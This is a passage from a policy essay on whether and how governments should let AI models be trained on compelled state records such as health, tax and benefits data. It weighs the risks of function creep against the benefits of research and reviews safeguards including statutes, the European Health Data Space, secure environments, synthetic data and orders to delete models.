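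A more difficult objection is that the state still has the records. A future government willing to break its promise could train its own model. Training Foresight took four days, so refusing permission today would barely slow such a government down. This objection holds for the custodian, but a police force or insurer that obtains the weights gets much of the value of records it could never have opened. Training therefore adds most to the risk when the weights may leave the custodian's system.

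### What greater capability adds

A conventional risk score estimates the likelihood of one outcome, such as a patient's return to hospital within a month, whereas a model like Foresight can forecast any event in its vocabulary. *TWICE* (2026) applies the same approach to intensive-care patients, to forecast what will happen to them and simulate how they would respond to treatment. It also describes an earlier model with three uses. A general-purpose model fine-tuned on the same records would have more uses, since it could also write letters to patients or summarise their files for an employer.

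Some of the new uses would be unsafe even if everyone involved meant well. Doctors give vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, to patients whose pressure is dangerously low. According to *TWICE*, a model trained on patient records may therefore predict lower blood pressure when a user adds a vasopressor to a patient's history. The link between the drug and low pressure helps with forecasting, but a doctor who used the same model to choose a treatment could conclude that the drug lowers blood pressure.

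Critics of strict rules can reply that withholding state records protects little, because a capable model can infer much from public data. Someone who posts about night shifts, a new diet and a sore foot may have revealed enough for a good model to identify possible diabetes. Developers can also train models on medical data from other sources. *TWICE* lists one model trained on data from 400,000 UK Biobank volunteers and another trained on data from 118 million patients in 310 health systems that pool their records. Keeping English GP records out of training won't prevent anyone from building a model that forecasts disease.

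This reply is good for common patterns but much weaker for particular facts. A model may guess from a man's posts that he is depressed, but his medical file gives the diagnosis, the date and the prescriptions, and an employer would treat that very differently from a guess. Many people also post almost nothing, and public sources are a poor substitute for linked tax and benefit histories. More capable models can also make a de-identified record more dangerous, because a model that draws good inferences from public posts could help match those posts to the dates in the record.

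### The cost of refusing

Refusing new uses of data can lead to deaths. Sudlow found that researchers often wait many months or even years for data held by NHS England, and that at the time of the review they could use many national datasets only for work on Covid. Keeping the promise to limit data to that purpose therefore also kept GP records out of national studies of cancer and dementia. The review's best example of the benefits of using data is RECOVERY, a British trial of Covid treatments that led doctors to use dexamethasone, a cheap steroid. By Sudlow's account, this saved hundreds of thousands of lives worldwide.

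A Welsh study of shingles vaccination shows more precisely what population records can reveal. In Wales, only people born on or after 2 September 1933 were ever eligible for the vaccine. *A natural experiment on the effect of herpes zoster vaccination on dementia* (Eyting et al., 2025) used health records to compare people born just before and just after that date. Vaccination jumped from 0.01 per cent among those a week too old to 47.2 per cent among those a week younger, but the two groups should have differed in almost nothing else. The study found that vaccination reduced the chance of a new dementia diagnosis over seven years by 3.5 percentage points, or about a fifth.

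That is about 35 fewer diagnoses for every 1,000 people vaccinated, though the uncertainty runs from 6 to 71. The review *Off-Target Effects of Recombinant Zoster Vaccine* says the study covered 282,541 people and reports consistent results from Australia. *The effect of shingles vaccination at different stages of the dementia disease course*, a later study of the Welsh programme, found fewer diagnoses of mild cognitive impairment and, among people who already had dementia, fewer deaths from it. Researchers couldn't have answered the original question with UK Biobank data, because the charity recruited people aged 40 to 69 from 2006 and so has almost nobody born in 1933.

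The Welsh researchers published a statistical comparison, and RECOVERY was a clinical trial. Neither required a custodian to release a trained model. Both are strong evidence for giving researchers access to records, but only indirect evidence for training general-purpose models on them. The benefits of training on a whole population's records may be large, but Foresight's developers had produced no checked results when the project stopped.

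Refusal would also hurt people whom other datasets miss, even though the rule is meant to protect them. Suppose 2 per cent of a community of 200,000 people have undetected kidney disease. If a screening model trained mostly on other groups misses 30 per cent of those cases, compared with 10 per cent elsewhere, it will overlook 800 more people in that community than it would at the 10 per cent rate.

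National data are necessary for some groups, but covering the whole population doesn't by itself remove bias. A patient whose doctor never tested her kidneys appears in the records as someone without kidney disease, and a model will learn from that omission. The British Heart Foundation's announcement nonetheless claimed that Foresight "can make unbiased predictions" because its data covered the whole population.

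The losses from refusal also build up each year, as does the risk of repurposing. A health service that waits 30 years for a perfectly secure arrangement will have gone without the findings it could have made from the data in that time.

### Prohibition, permission by statute and broad reuse

Prominent critics of data reuse tend not to call for a complete ban on training with state records. The legislative proposal closest to such a ban is a 2025 bill by the US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal. It would let people sue companies that train AI models on their personal data without clear, affirmative consent, according to National Law Review's *Senators Introduce Legislation to Curb Use of Personal Data and Copyrighted Works* (2025). For compelled data, which people had no choice but to give, this would come close to prohibiting training by companies. But the bill covers personal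 data in general and wasn't designed for state records.

In *The Dangers of Consolidating All Government Information*, written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, Guariglia and Trujillo (2025) defend the separation of American agencies' records, which they say was meant partly to stop one branch of government from using another's files to punish or harass people. They are writing about merged databases, but the point also applies to a model trained on several agencies' records, which could combine the information that was kept separate. Although medConfidential is hostile to Foresight, it accepts training inside a secure environment on the records of people who haven't objected.

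Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier want the law to bind each model to the purpose for which its data were collected. They present this as a way to support research, since patients and the public can more easily back a medical model if an insurer can't later buy it. They also argue that medical research merits generous rules because it benefits the public, and that this justification doesn't extend to a company reusing the results for its own ends. That seems right, and it partly answers the case for broad reuse, because the lives saved by RECOVERY don't justify reusing a medical model to improve insurance pricing.

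Regulators have also asked legislatures to set the rules. In an October resolution on the responsible use of AI in health and health research, Canada's privacy commissioners (2026) called for laws requiring AI systems to meet six principles, including transparency and accountability. Because this framework is general, it is less demanding than the Norwegian regulator's advice that parliament should clearly authorise training on former claimants' files.

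The Tony Blair Institute and the Entrepreneurs Network argue for broad reuse in their joint report on the National Data Library, which describes Britain's data infrastructure as fragmented and its advantages as wasted. The Bennett School of Public Policy (2025) at Cambridge identified three goals in that report and the government's own plans, one of which is to supply large training datasets for AI. In the United States, senators Ted Budd and Andy Kim have proposed that the standards agency NIST write guidelines for making government data ready for AI developers (Bloomberg Government, *Government to Ready Data for AI Firms in Bipartisan Senate Bill*, 2026). Preparing data doesn't decide which records developers may have, but it makes each later release easier.

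Supporters of reuse disagree about how tightly to control it. Sudlow calls health data "critical national infrastructure" but would give access only to trained analysts with approved projects. *How Rules for Publicly Available Data Are Shaping the Future of AI* (2026), from the American technology think tank ITIF, favours training on publicly available personal data, including government records, with technical opt-outs and safeguards against harmful outputs. Those conditions are reasonable for records that anyone can already read, but they would protect confidential records poorly once the model's weights had left the custodian.

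### The version that survives

The record of function creep supports a rule that a custodian should allow training with compelled data only if the project would remain acceptable even after its promise about later use had failed. It doesn't support a ban on all such training, because nobody knows how often these promises fail, a failure does limited damage when the model is narrow and stays with its custodian, and refusing to allow training also harms people.

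Suppose a tax office receives a request for a helpline model that it would run itself and replace every two years. If a later minister gave the model to the police, the harm could be serious, but it would depend mainly on what the police could extract from it, which the office can test and limit before it agrees. Suppose a university also requests a model to forecast which small firms will fail. The case for that model is good if it stays in a secure environment but much weaker if a lender might obtain it, so the office should base its decision on who will hold the weights.

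In the third request, a company wants the letters to train a general-purpose model whose weights it will publish. The office couldn't enforce a promise about later use against anyone who downloaded the weights. Strong technical protection might hide individual taxpayers, but the model would still expose patterns in the letters to everyone, including what people in financial trouble tend to write before they stop paying. The office should refuse unless a legislature has considered these consequences and voted for the release.

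A statute offers more protection than a minister's assurance, because a minister can abandon an assurance quickly, while repealing a law takes a public vote and judges can enforce it until then. But a later parliament can still repeal it, so a statute alone shouldn't settle whether to allow training either. Any such rule can do less after training when the model is more capable and its weights will be shared more widely, so the case for training such a model must be stronger before it starts.

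## Safeguards for training on state data, judged by the record

Safeguards for training on state data rest on promises, laws, institutions, technical methods or the absence of the data. A custodian can combine several, but if one department controls them all, it can remove them with a single decision.

### Promises and contracts

Policies, contract terms and public assurances are the quickest safeguards to adopt, because they need no vote. In April 2025 the White House budget office told federal agencies to write AI contracts that permanently bar vendors from training commercial models on non-public agency data, unless the agency explicitly consents. Such a clause gives the agency a claim against a vendor that trains without permission, but the agency can still consent without asking the people in the records.

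Breaches are hard to detect because a vendor that trained on the data would hold most of the evidence. In *State says resident data is safe with state AI tool*, Smith (2026) reported that Massachusetts officials had said resident data was safe with the state's AI assistant. Privacy advocates had doubts, and legislators were weighing bills on data privacy and AI.

A custodian can also make conflicting promises in different places. The Scottish government asked more than 130,000 schoolchildren about subjects such as bullying and sexual experiences. According to medConfidential, which cites BBC reports, the form assured pupils that the local authority would not tell anyone their answers, but a separate website said researchers might receive individual responses. A charity set up by the government then advertised the data to outside researchers. After an outcry, the government and researchers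 deleted the data, but this would not have removed its influence from a model already trained on it.

### What American guidance leaves out

GAO's March 2026 audit examined the main American policies on privacy and AI. Its experts identified ten risks, including the reuse of data beyond its original purpose and the difficulty of removing data from AI systems. The Office of Management and Budget had told agencies to update their privacy policies for AI without naming the kinds of privacy risk to consider.

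GAO also compared the guidance with ten practical challenges. It judged that the guidance fully addressed two of them, staff skills and expanding the use of AI with privacy protections, and partly addressed the other eight. The missing parts were:

- clear rules and best practices for agencies that build AI systems themselves
- ways to audit a model that contains sensitive data without exposing the data
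- advice on storing sensitive data so that agencies can separate it from the rest
- measures of how well an AI system protects privacy
- specific tools for protecting data, such as differential privacy
- instructions for covering AI in the privacy assessments that agencies already carry out
- steps to make sure that people understand what they are consenting to
- factors to consider when privacy protections make a system less accurate

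The lack of rules for agencies that build their own systems is especially serious for compelled data, because the Department of Veterans Affairs plans to train models on its own patients' records. The experts also warned that agencies could use the Privacy Act's routine use exception to justify very broad uses of data with AI.

GAO recommended that the budget office give examples of the risks and fill the eight gaps by issuing new guidance or sharing information between agencies. The budget office did not comment, and GAO can't compel it to act. In 2013 GAO suggested that Congress consider strengthening consumer privacy law, but Congress had not done so by March 2026.

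Better guidance would also be easy to withdraw. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required NIST to write guidelines for evaluating differential privacy. President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025, although the agencies had already acted on the tasks it assigned them. The budget office replaced its two main AI memos that April.

### Statutes, penalties and the right to sue

A legislature could name the one model an agency may train and prohibit every other use. No country appears to have done this. The laws that permit police forces and Europol to train models cover whole classes of software.

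Germany's toll law suggests how to write a narrower statute. Such a statute might let a tax office train a model to answer taxpayers' questions but bar anyone from using, transferring or seizing the model under any other law. The ban should cover copies held by contractors, since American census law once protected only the bureau's own copies. It should also cover fine-tuned versions, or an agency could change the weights slightly and argue that it had a different model. A later legislature could still remove these protections, as Congress did when it suspended census secrecy in 1942.

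Criminal penalties usually apply to the employee who releases the data, who may be following orders. Section 7217 of the US tax code, by contrast, makes it a crime for the president, the vice-president, their staff and most cabinet members to ask the IRS to audit a particular taxpayer or to stop an audit. IRS employees who receive such a request must report it. A similar rule could make it an offence for a minister to ask a custodian to run a model for an unlisted purpose. It would work only if prosecutors were willing to charge a minister, and section 7217 has led to no well-known prosecution.

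People also need a way to challenge a training project in court, ideally before it starts. South Korea's Constitutional Court dismissed the complaints about airport photographs because the project was over. A statute could avoid that outcome by requiring public notice before training and letting courts decide a case even after the custodian has deleted the data. It could give the right to sue to both the people in the records and the people on whom an agency uses the model. American legislators have less freedom to grant such rights, because the Supreme Court held in 2021 that a plaintiff in federal court must show concrete harm even if Congress has created a right to sue.

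Taiwan shows that courts can review the general rules for reusing data, not just individual projects. *Scaling Electronic Health Record Foundation Models for Population Health Management* (2025) describes a model trained on Taiwan's national health insurance database, which it reports holds more than two decades of claims and covers over 99 per cent of the population. It states that this use of de-identified data raises no ethical or legal concerns about confidentiality. But in 2022 Taiwan's Constitutional Court had held that the law on reusing the database was deficient, partly because it gave patients no way to opt out, and had allowed three years to correct it.

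### The European Health Data Space

The most detailed law on access to health records for training is the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2025/327 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), which creates the European Health Data Space. Each member state must have a health data access body that decides who may reuse health records. Requirements for secure environments apply from 26 March 2027, according to Kennedys' *The European Health Data Space is in force*, and most of the rules on reuse apply two years later.

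The European Health Data Space Regulation allows health data to be used to train, test and evaluate algorithms, including those in medical devices and AI systems (McDermott, *European Health Data Space Regulation enters into force*). This use falls under scientific research related to health or care, so a company would struggle to get records for a general-purpose model that also writes adverts. The regulation forbids using the data for marketing, for decisions that harm the people concerned, such as raising their insurance premiums, and for developing harmful products.

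Under the text in EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2022)197*, an applicant must explain the intended use and its expected benefit, and the access body must refuse any application that does not meet the requirements. The body provides anonymous data unless the applicant shows that the intended use requires coded records, and users work on the data in a secure environment. It can instead provide a statistical answer without giving the applicant access to the records.

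People may opt out at any time without giving a reason, though national law can allow exceptions. A company that takes personal data out of the secure environment, tries to identify patients or uses the data for a forbidden purpose faces a fine of up to €20 million or 4 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

These rules are stricter than anything that governed Foresight, but they restrict models less than records, and governments less than companies. A permit can last ten years and be extended once, by up to ten more. The data in the secure environment must be deleted within six months of the permit's expiry, but that requirement does not mention models trained on the data. If a model's weights contain no personal data, a developer might lawfully take it out of the environment and sell it to an insurer, because the insurer would not be using the health data itself. Each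 country may also decide whether its public bodies can be fined.

### Custodians that can refuse

The European access bodies will have a legal duty to refuse some applications, which their staff can cite when a minister presses them to approve one. Finland has had a similar body, Findata, since 2020. A duty to refuse is more useful if the head of the body has a fixed term and ministers can't cut its budget in response to a refusal.

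Fixed terms can also fail to protect officials. The commissioner of the US Bureau of Labor Statistics serves a four-year term, but Trump dismissed Erika McEntarfer in August 2025, hours after the bureau published weak employment figures. The director of the Census Bureau has a five-year term, but to dismiss the director, the president is only required to give Congress the reasons. A term protects an official properly only if the law restricts the grounds for dismissal and courts uphold the restriction.

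Governments can also abolish the body that holds the data. NHS Digital made the promise about pandemic records in 2020. NHS England absorbed NHS Digital in 2023, and the Health Bill would give NHS England's data functions to the health secretary. Britain's new Health Data Research Service has funding for only five years, according to medConfidential. It will soon need that funding renewed, which gives it a reason to avoid annoying the people who will decide.

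Some university custodians are more independent of ministers. HIC, at the University of Dundee, reserves the right to refuse the release of any model from its secure environment, according to HIC Services' *Disclosure control of AI/ML models*. But such centres usually hold state records under agreements with public bodies, and those bodies could give the same records to a more compliant custodian. Independence also has a drawback, since a custodian could refuse a good cancer study as easily as a minister's request.

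### A public register of models

A register would let outsiders learn that a model exists while they can still object. A useful entry would list the records used, the legal authority and the permitted purpose. It would also list where the weights are, who may run them and when the custodian will delete them.

Existing registers show how little such entries can reveal. medConfidential (2025) found one line in the 2020 register of NHS data uses that could have covered Foresight, but the project began three years later and the line did not describe it. Ministers made Britain's register of government algorithms mandatory, but nine months later, in November 2024, the Guardian reported that no Whitehall department had registered a system since. Dozens of entries followed. The EU's AI Act creates a database of high-risk systems, but police and migration systems, which people whose records were compelled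 have most reason to ask about, go in a section closed to the public.

Officials have little incentive to complete a register that might attract a lawsuit. A legislature could give them one by making registration a condition of lawful training, so that an unregistered model would be unlawful to use. Even then, a register would reveal a change of purpose only if officials recorded it honestly.

### Training where the records are kept

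The staff of a secure data environment, also called a trusted research environment, check every result before it leaves. In a table, they might look for a cell that describes only two or three patients. They can't check a model this way, because nobody can read millions of weights and tell whether they contain a patient's data. DARE UK's *GRAIMATTER* warns that these environments lack mature controls for models.

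*Safe machine learning model release from Trusted Research Environments* (2022) describes SACRO-ML, software that helps staff check models before release. Before training, it uses the type of model, its settings and the data to estimate the privacy risk. After training, it runs attacks on the model, such as membership inference. Staff can then refuse to release the model or ask for changes.

Membership attacks are an imperfect guide to privacy risk. *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference* (2026) concludes that attacks using a reasonable amount of computing are unreliable against competitive models that have not overfitted, or fitted their training examples too closely. It warns that custodians who rely on such attacks may exaggerate the danger and make models needlessly less useful. It also argues that people can plausibly deny most of what an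 attacker infers about them. These findings are reassuring for many conventional models, but the review leaves generative models to future work and accepts that they memorise. Deniability also offers little protection against a government agency, which can open an investigation on a guess.

Data custodians disagree about whether models should leave their secure environments. UK LLC (2026), which runs one for long-term population studies, does not let researchers bring models in or take them out. The Eastern England Secure Data Environment, in its *Eastern England SDE Researcher Model Disclosure Control SOP* (2026), sets out how researchers should assess a model's privacy risks before exporting it. *How to safely RELEASE-AI models* (Crespi-Boixader, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes 28 recommendations that would match the checks to the likelihood of an attack and the harm a leak could do. One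 option is hosted access, in which outsiders can only query the model.

UK LLC's ban is the safest policy for the people in the records, but it also keeps a useful model from patients it might help. UK LLC says it will probably relax its rule on bringing models in, and it keeps the whole policy under review. It also requires researchers to get new ethical approval and submit a new application before adding AI to an approved project, which may be a more valuable rule. Under that rule, an approval that predated Foresight by three years would not have covered it.

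Secure environments can also fail to control what their own users do. UK Biobank's platform had a function that let users download the data, according to medConfidential. The group also says that the centre behind Foresight gave each of its projects access to all the data the centre held in NHS England's environment, so outsiders can't tell which datasets a project used. Secure environments don't stop a model's scope from growing either. NHS England's page on Foresight lists plans to add doctors' notes, blood tests and scans, and models have been shown to copy notes more readily than other kinds of record.

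The main limit of a secure environment is that it protects records from researchers and outsiders, but not from the government that owns it. A new minister who controls the custodian can change the access rules, approve a new purpose or order staff to export a trained model's weights. Strong differential privacy would still limit what anyone could learn about an individual from those weights, and unlearning would be a poor substitute for it, but neither technique would stop the minister from opening the underlying records.

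### Synthetic records

Synthetic data are artificial records that imitate real ones. A developer usually trains a generator on the real records and uses it to produce records of invented patients with similar combinations of age, illness and treatment. Another developer can then train a model on these records without seeing the real ones.

A synthetic data generator is a model trained on personal data, so it can memorise people's records. If only one woman in a district has a particular rare disease and three children, the generator may produce a record almost identical to hers. Theresa Stadler, Bristena Oprisanu and Carmela Troncoso tested a range of generators in 2022 and found that the synthetic data either failed to prevent privacy attacks or lost much of its usefulness. They also found it hard to predict which people would remain exposed. A custodian should therefore test a synthetic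 dataset for leaks before releasing it, as it would test a model.

The realism of synthetic data is also hard to judge, which is the subject of *Synthetic but Not Realistic* (2026). A synthetic dataset can match the average blood pressure of real patients and still lose the connection between a drug and its side effect. Developers who need that connection will ask for a closer imitation, which increases the risk of reproducing a real patient's record.

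A safer kind of synthetic data starts from published averages or written rules and uses no personal records. A benefits agency could invent a claimant with two children and a part-time job, and work out the correct payment from the regulations. A model trained on such cases would learn the rules well but nothing about how real claimants behave, so a later government could not use it to find them.

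### Records that no longer exist, or never did

A custodian can't hand over data that it never collected or has already destroyed. New York City relied on this when it created a municipal identity card in 2014. Many immigrants without legal status used the card, and the city law allowed officials to destroy copies of applicants' documents at the end of 2016, partly in case a hostile administration asked for them. After Trump won the election that November, two state legislators sued to stop the destruction, arguing that the records were needed for security. A judge ruled for the city in April 2017, and the city stopped keeping copies of new applicants' documents.

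The case shows both the strength and the weakness of a destruction date. Someone who wants the records will try to extend the date just before it arrives. Training creates a second weakness, because a model trained on the records before that date keeps what it learned after they are destroyed. A rule on destruction should therefore also set a date for destroying the model's weights.

Storing records separately slows a government that wants to combine them, but does not stop it. American states run the federal food assistance programme and hold its applicants' details, so the Agriculture Department has to ask them for data it would already have in a single national database. In March 2025 Trump ordered agencies to remove barriers to sharing data and to seek full access to state records from programmes that receive federal money. The department then demanded five years of applicants' names,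 addresses and social security numbers from every state. Many states complied. Others sued, and in October 2025 a federal judge stopped the department from withholding money from them for refusing.

Destroying records or keeping them separate can prevent useful research. A strict rule against keeping or linking health records would have made the Welsh study of shingles vaccination impossible, because it relied on years of linked records. Destruction and separation are better suited to data that soon stops being useful, such as copies of identity documents, than to medical histories.

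### Orders to delete a model

When safeguards fail, a regulator can order a developer to delete a model as well as the data. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, first did so in 2019. Its order against Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had harvested data from Facebook users, covered "any algorithms or equations" that came even partly from the data, according to Mintz (2024). The company had filed for bankruptcy the year before, so few people remained to carry out the order.

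In January 2021, the FTC ordered Everalbum, a photo app, to destroy within 90 days every model or algorithm it had developed with improperly obtained data. The company had kept pictures from people who had closed their accounts and had used customers' photos to develop face recognition. As Digiday's *Why the FTC is forcing tech firms to kill their algorithms* explains, deleting only the photos would have let the company keep what its algorithms had learned from them. The FTC later made similar orders against the owner of a weight-loss app for children and against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid.

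It is harder to tell whether companies obeyed. Everalbum had to confirm the deletion in a sworn statement, which exposed it to prosecution if it lied. But no independent inspection of its computers has become public, and an inspector might miss a copy on an employee's drive or inside another product. Regulators could make checks easier by requiring developers to log every copy of a model's weights from the start.

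The FTC has since become less enthusiastic about the remedy. In March 2026 commissioner Mark Meador said such deletions "are viewed as the more extreme measures", but that all options remained open, according to Law360's *US FTC could be headed away from data deletion remedies*. The commission has also cancelled a 2024 order against an AI writing company, according to Hogan Lovells' *In rare move, FTC sets aside Rytr Order for burdening AI innovation*. That order concerned fake reviews and did not require the company to delete a model, but the commission could reopen a deletion order in the same way.

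There appears to be no public case of a regulator forcing a government to delete a trained model. The FTC polices companies and has no such power over federal agencies. European data protection authorities do have power over most public bodies, and the EDPB accepted in a 2024 opinion that they may order the deletion of an unlawfully trained model. In the closest example, the UK's ICO ordered the tax authority, HMRC, in 2019 to delete the voiceprints of about five million callers it had enrolled in a voice recognition system without valid consent. HMRC complied, and could do so without dismantling the system because each voiceprint belonged to one person. An order to delete a model that runs a public service would meet much more resistance, and the legislature might override it, as happened with Europol's data.

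### A benefits agency and a national model

Suppose a benefits agency holds ten years of claims from eight million people, including details of their earnings, rent, illnesses and household members, and letters explaining missed appointments. A company building a national general-purpose model with the government's support asks for all of these records. The agency could hand them over, train a narrow model itself, or supply only statistics. To compare these choices, assume that a government hostile to some claimants takes office five years later and controls the agency.

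That government could open the agency's own records whichever choice the agency had made, so the useful comparison is how much each choice would add to the power of the government or anyone else.

| Choice | What leaves the agency | What it adds to a hostile government's power | What the agency can still undo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand over the records | Ten years of claims, and a model trained on them | A second copy outside the agency, and a tool that other bodies can use | Very little |
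| Train a narrow model in a secure environment | Only checked results | A forecast that may help to select people, depending on what it predicts | It can delete the weights |
| Supply statistics | Tables that anyone can read | Little, if the tables are coarse | Nothing, but there is little to undo |

Handing the records to the company would remove the agency's staff as an obstacle. If staff refused to search for claimants of one nationality, officials could order the company to do it, or hire the engineers who already had the data. Police forces and local councils could use a model trained on the records without receiving a file. They might fine-tune it to recognise the letters of people who hide a partner or an income. If the company had published the weights, landlords and foreign governments could do the same. A contract limiting the company to approved uses would offer little protection,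 because a new government could change it.

A company can build a capable model from such data, as the Taiwanese project and *A Nationwide Japanese Medical Claims Foundation Model* (2026) suggest for medical claims. A request to use the data is therefore reasonable, but a more capable model is also more useful to a hostile government.

A narrow model could estimate how many days a new claim will take, so that managers can move staff to busy offices. The agency would train it in a secure environment under a statute that permits only this use, and delete the weights after two years. A hostile government could repeal the statute and keep the weights, but a model that forecasts waiting times would be of little help in finding people.

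The result would be different if the model predicted which claimants will lose contact with the agency. Suppose the government wants to find 40,000 people, or 0.5 per cent of claimants, who tend to lose contact because they fear officials. If it investigates the 400,000 claimants with the highest scores, or 5 per cent of the total, and 16,000 of them are people it wants to find, its success rate is 4 per cent, eight times the rate from choosing at random. This model would be just as narrow and well guarded as the one for waiting times. The agency should therefore judge a proposed model by what its predictions could be used for, as well as by where the weights will be kept.

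**Statistics** would give the company counts of claims by county, year and type of benefit, with small numbers withheld. The agency could also share its rulebook and fictional examples of correctly decided claims. A hostile government would learn almost nothing new from any of this material. The agency would have to resist requests for more detailed tables, because counts by city block helped soldiers find Japanese Americans in 1942.

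The company could fairly object that its model would then explain the rules well but handle real claimants' cases badly. A man whose hours change every week and who cares for a sick parent may not resemble any invented example. The agency can meet much of this need through retrieval, by running the general-purpose model on its own computers and giving it his file when he calls.

On these assumptions, the agency should supply the statistics and the rulebook, build the waiting-time model if it needs one, and refuse to hand over the claims.
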